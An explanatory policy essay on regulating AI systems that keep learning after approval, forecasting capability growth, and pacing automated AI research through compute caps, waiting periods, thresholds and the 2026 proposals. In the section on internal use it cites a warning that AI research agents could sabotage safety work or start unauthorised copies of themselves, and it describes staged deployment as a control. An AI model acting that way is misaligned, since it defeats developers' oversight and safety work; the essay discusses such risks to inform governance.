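Regulators have already had to decide how a product can change after they approve it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The maker can then introduce the changes covered by the plan without a new submission for each one.

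For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. The plan would specify where the new images would come from, how accurate the retrained program must be, and what happens if it fails. If the maker later wanted the program to recommend treatments, the plan would not cover that change, because the result would be a different product.

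The guidance covers both devices that update automatically and those that people update, according to StarFish Medical, a company in the device industry. But Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that, according to an FDA official, the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI devices, which learn on their own.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to what it calls high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and hiring tools. Before selling such a system, the provider must have it assessed against the act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For most uses outside regulated products, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

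Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documents. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that point. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, takes this to mean that learning must stay within the limits set by the original risk assessment.

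The EU amended Article 43 in July 2026, but the European Commission's page *Article 43* still shows the earlier wording. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent summary of the amendments, lists no change to the exception, but it omits all the amendments to Article 43, so a provider should check the amended regulation itself. The obligations for high-risk systems now begin later than first planned, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

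Article 15, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires providers of systems that continue to learn after deployment to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might learn from the careers of the people a company employs. If it ranks older applicants too low, the company hires fewer of them and the tool receives less data that could correct the error, so each round of learning can reinforce it.

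It is often unclear which changes a first assessment covers. Schnurr gives the example of a company that regularly retrains a hiring tool on the past year's applications, which may slightly change how well the tool works for different groups. Providers have a reason to describe their planned changes as broadly as the regulator will accept, because they will then need fewer new assessments later.

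An approved change to one system can also cause problems in another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms afterwards. The first system's maker updates it under an approved plan, and its estimates become more accurate. But the alarm system is still set up for the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Assessing each system separately would not reveal this problem.

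### Can the same approach work for general-purpose systems?

A plan of this kind works when the maker knows roughly what the product will learn, as with the tumour program, which will learn about scans. A general-purpose assistant might learn tax law from one user and network security from another, and its developer can't list these changes beforehand.

EU law also lacks a starting point for comparison because, as Schnurr notes, general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment that defines their purpose. A company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of such a system becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have it assessed. But an agent with access to a company's files could begin comparing applicants as part of a larger task, even though nobody deployed it for hiring. Schnurr thinks this may require further guidance, because the rule assumes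 that a person chose the new purpose.

Continued learning makes it harder to decide which models to regulate and who is responsible for them. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that some laws select models by the computing used to train them, which becomes a worse measure of ability if models keep learning in use. There could also be at least as many different models as users. In one of the paper's examples, a developer takes care to prevent racial discrimination, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent caused the change but probably knows the least about how to prevent it. Regulators could respond by monitoring each user's copy, which would reduce privacy somewhat, or by controlling what developers allow their models to learn.

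The second response could keep much of the FDA's approach. A developer that can't list what a system will learn can still specify how it will learn, which tests every update must pass, and when learning must stop. Its plan could also list what must not change, such as the refusal to help with weapons. The plan could include proposals from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, such as a new evaluation whenever drift exceeds a set limit, detailed logs of what the system learned, and certification that continues after release.

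This guarantee would be weaker than the one for a medical device. The FDA can judge whether a program for reading scans is accurate enough, because the maker can measure its accuracy on scans with known results. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether a general-purpose system is still safe, and a limit on drift can only catch changes in the behaviours that are measured. It is also hard to write an assessment of effects for changes that nobody has foreseen.

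Developers could reduce the problem by limiting what a general-purpose system may learn in a particular job. A hospital's assistant might learn opening hours, staff preferences and form layouts, but not how to calculate doses. Its developer could list those changes in advance, store them as text, and test what happens when they go wrong. Developers can't do this for an assistant that learns whatever its users teach it, and neither American nor European rules yet provide a way to approve such an assistant in advance.

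## Forecasting and pacing growth between model generations

If a developer freezes an assistant's weights and restricts its memory, the developer doesn't have to approve what the assistant learns. But the next model may still be far more capable than the current one. Controlling growth then means predicting how much more capable each new generation will be and, if necessary, delaying it.

### What developers can predict

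Developers can predict a new model's average error at guessing the next token quite well. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results, which researchers call a scaling law:

average error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model was, because text is partly unpredictable. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives an error of 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about 100 times as much computing and lowers the error to 1.81. OpenAI used a similar law to predict GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

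However, a fall from 1.94 to 1.81 doesn't tell a developer whether the new model will be able to break into a company's network. One reason is that small gains in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it:

| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer who predicts that the next model will get each step right 97% of the time, give or take two points, has made a good forecast of the steps. But the forecast for the whole task runs from 36% to 82%. (A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than the table suggests.)

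This arithmetic also explains much of the dispute over whether models gain abilities suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that seemed to be absent from smaller models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improved gradually when partly correct answers earned credit. Both observations can be true of the same model. For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because an intruder who completes 19 of the 20 steps has not broken in.

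Forecasters now rely more on trends in what models can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and finds that the length of task models can complete unaided doubles about every eight months. A developer can extend this trend into next year, but that would not predict a speed-up in progress.

AI progress seems to have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November report on Anthropic by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That uncertainty makes a large difference to yearly growth. An ability that used to double every eight months would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the old rate, 3.9-fold at 1.3 times that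 rate, and 23-fold at three times that rate.

CSET concluded in January that the existing evidence was not good enough to forecast automated AI research, and that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Developers can use forecasts to decide how early to prepare, but forecasts can't replace testing the model they have built.

### Ways to slow growth or stage it

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest thing to limit because developers know how much they will use before training starts. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI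 Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) points out that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed. A compute threshold lets regulators identify such models before anyone knows what those abilities are.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty based on a compute threshold. Auditors would examine any model above the threshold, along with its developer's information security and management, and an international network of safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. But a fixed threshold allows more capable models as software improves. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, a model trained just below the limit in three years will match one that would take eight times the limit today.

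A regulator could instead limit the compute that goes into research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company report how it uses its chips, that an independent auditor check the report, and that the share of compute used to make models more capable be capped. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and the company uses most of the freed chips to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway phase of self-improvement, by a year.

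The cap limits only the share of compute used for research, however, and companies keep buying chips. Reducing that share from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4, but a company that doubled its chips every year would return to its original amount of research compute in a little over two years.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. A length that doubled every eight months would then double every 16 months, growing 1.7-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. But the model assumes that progress in software depends on compute for experiments, so it leaves out the case that worries people most, in which AI researchers keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips.

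Developers can also set thresholds on ability. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes how a company can decide in advance which test results would signal a serious risk and which safeguards each result would require, and prepare to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. IFP, a think tank in Washington, applies the same idea to automated research. Officials would identify the activities most likely to cause severe harm, and a company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move its chips and staff to other work, such as building applications. Deciding early avoids arguments over the rule when a very valuable model is ready for release. But thresholds rely on tests, which may fail to bring out an ability the model has.

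Tests before public release can come too late. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that competition may push companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents, which could sabotage safety work or start unauthorised copies of themselves.

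Staged internal use is meant to limit this danger. A company might first let a few testers run the new model on an isolated network. It could then give the model ordinary research tasks without access to training code or weights, and widen its access only after reviewing what the model did. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, reports that about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. A first stage covering 1% of them would still involve 300 agents, but a fault would affect far less of the company's research.

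A waiting period is stricter. The company may test a new model, sell it or use it for safety work, but for a set time it may not use the model to make future models more capable. Suppose the next generation needs 240 days of research at the present speed, and the new model would double that speed. With no wait, the work takes 120 days. With a 60-day wait, the company does 60 days' worth at the old speed and the remaining 180 days' worth in 90 days, so the work takes 150 days in all. The wait has delayed the next generation by 30 days. In general,

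delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/s)

where s is how many times faster the new model makes research:

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore slows research only a little while AI contributes little to it, and slows it more as AI's contribution grows. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a compatible conclusion. It predicts that a cap would slow research at once, while a waiting period would have more of its effect later, and it recommends combining the two if politically feasible. It also considers a freeze, which would bar any model above a set level of ability from AI research.

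### What the companies' own thresholds require

The three leading American developers have written thresholds for AI research ability into their safety frameworks. In the versions they published in 2025, the thresholds were roughly as follows:

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automated AI research, shown for instance by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
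| Google DeepMind | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
| Anthropic | The model can do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company | The model can dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities |

OpenAI required stronger security at its lower threshold, mainly to prevent theft of the model. It committed to halting further development at the higher threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind set stricter security levels for each threshold and also planned to review the safety case before large-scale internal use. According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "High" for self-improvement, which is the lower of its two thresholds.

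Thresholds based on the speed of research can be slow to confirm. OpenAI's example counts only if the faster pace lasts for several months. If research ran at five times its old speed for three months before the company was sure, it would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the old speed. OpenAI's framework therefore also includes an earlier sign, a research agent that outperforms human scientists, but that sign is harder to define.

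Anthropic used to promise to pause training if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a milder provision, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. So the promises are weakest when competition is most intense, which is also when a pause would be most useful.

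### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and stressed that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, is that no company or country can slow progress alone.

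Dario Amodei went further. In September he called on the industry to slow down, and on 30 November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. The law would require them to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block releases and internal training. Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a significantly more capable model can help improve later ones. But he rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

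Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version of this plan. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and has delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. The company calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

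Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has estimated what each measure would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the median delays at:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

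The six-week delay to pretraining has a much smaller effect. In Lifland's model, it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these numbers are very uncertain, and the figures for a waiting period assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid it with five updates that each improved a model by 10%, for a total improvement of 61%. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that had completed its wait.

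Whether two months is enough depends on how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years, so he would stop AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. AISI doesn't take a side in its primer, but observes that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. In its letter to the prime minister, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI described current safety methods as having "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Two months would give developers time to run existing tests, but probably not to invent the new ones they need.

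### Whether anyone can enforce a limit

Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. Compute caps and waiting periods are clearer than the general idea, but both have to work against companies that may want to cheat. A company could obey a waiting period on the chips that inspectors watch and run the new model on others. For this reason, Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that almost any limit on research, including one that doesn't mention compute, needs verified records of how the company uses its chips.

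Those records would list every job a company runs, how many chip-hours it took, who started it and which model and data it used. In a longer version of the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. If they are right, a company could hide some research but not most of it. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. For example, training a coding assistant to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful for building the next model.

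A cruder rule would be easier to check because auditors would not have to distinguish one kind of research from another. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to run existing ones. Safety research would lose its compute too, unless the rule made an exception for it, in which case auditors would again have to tell the kinds of research apart.

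Another technical objection is that a limit only postpones progress, because companies would keep buying chips and could train much larger models almost as soon as the limit ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* accepts that this could happen, but only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if progress can then catch up with where it would have been. A government could reduce the danger of a sudden jump by raising a cap in small steps. The jump would be much harder to prevent if a new administration abruptly repealed the limit.

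Governments do have ways to put pressure on AI developers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI needs huge amounts of compute from a specific supply chain. American officials have already held models back. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These cases concerned access to finished models, which is easier to control than research inside a company, but they show that a government can delay a frontier developer.

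### Whether the companies and governments will do it

Each company has a reason to keep going even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that delayed by six weeks could lose much of its lead. A law that binds every frontier company would remove this problem within one country.

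AI companies can't easily coordinate a slowdown themselves. Antitrust law in the United States restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and judges may not accept good intentions as a defence. A private pact to delay new models could therefore be illegal, which is a strong objection to voluntary coordination. Each company may still slow down on its own. Antitrust law is a weak objection to a waiting period imposed by Congress, because that would not be an agreement between companies.

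American law can't bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. A two-month delay would fit within that lead, but the year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain could use up all of it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the lead in months is the wrong measure. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and as AI does more of the research, compute can increasingly substitute for researchers. An American company that had slowed down could run more AI researchers and more experiments than its Chinese rivals once it sped up again.

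This argument is reasonable, but it depends on export controls still keeping advanced chips out of China and on nobody stealing the weights of American models. It also justifies only a limited slowdown. A slowdown lasting several years would probably require an agreement between the two countries. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to reach an accord in 2027.

Some critics distrust the companies' motives. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. EconoTimes asked in *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) whether the September call was a safety measure or a strategic retreat, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the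 proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small firms that build on existing models. It could still help the leaders, because an equal delay for everyone keeps them ahead, and a newcomer might struggle to pay for the audits. Investors did not seem to expect the plan to hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though one morning's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence. Congress could reduce the leaders' advantage by having a public agency write the tests and charging companies for audits in proportion to their size.

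*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are also building the technology they warn about. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it also says that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily a good goal. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told ABC News that full automation was probably the worst idea in human history.

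Amodei's defence is that a leading company can draw the others towards safer practices, since they compete for the same staff and customers. He admits that such a company also speeds up the whole field. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even though its leaders ask for one.

Anthropic asks Congress for 60 to 90 days but has adopted 14, and it can drop those if a rival pulls ahead. This inconsistency is a good reason to give voluntary promises little weight, but not to reject a law, because the law would restrict Anthropic too.
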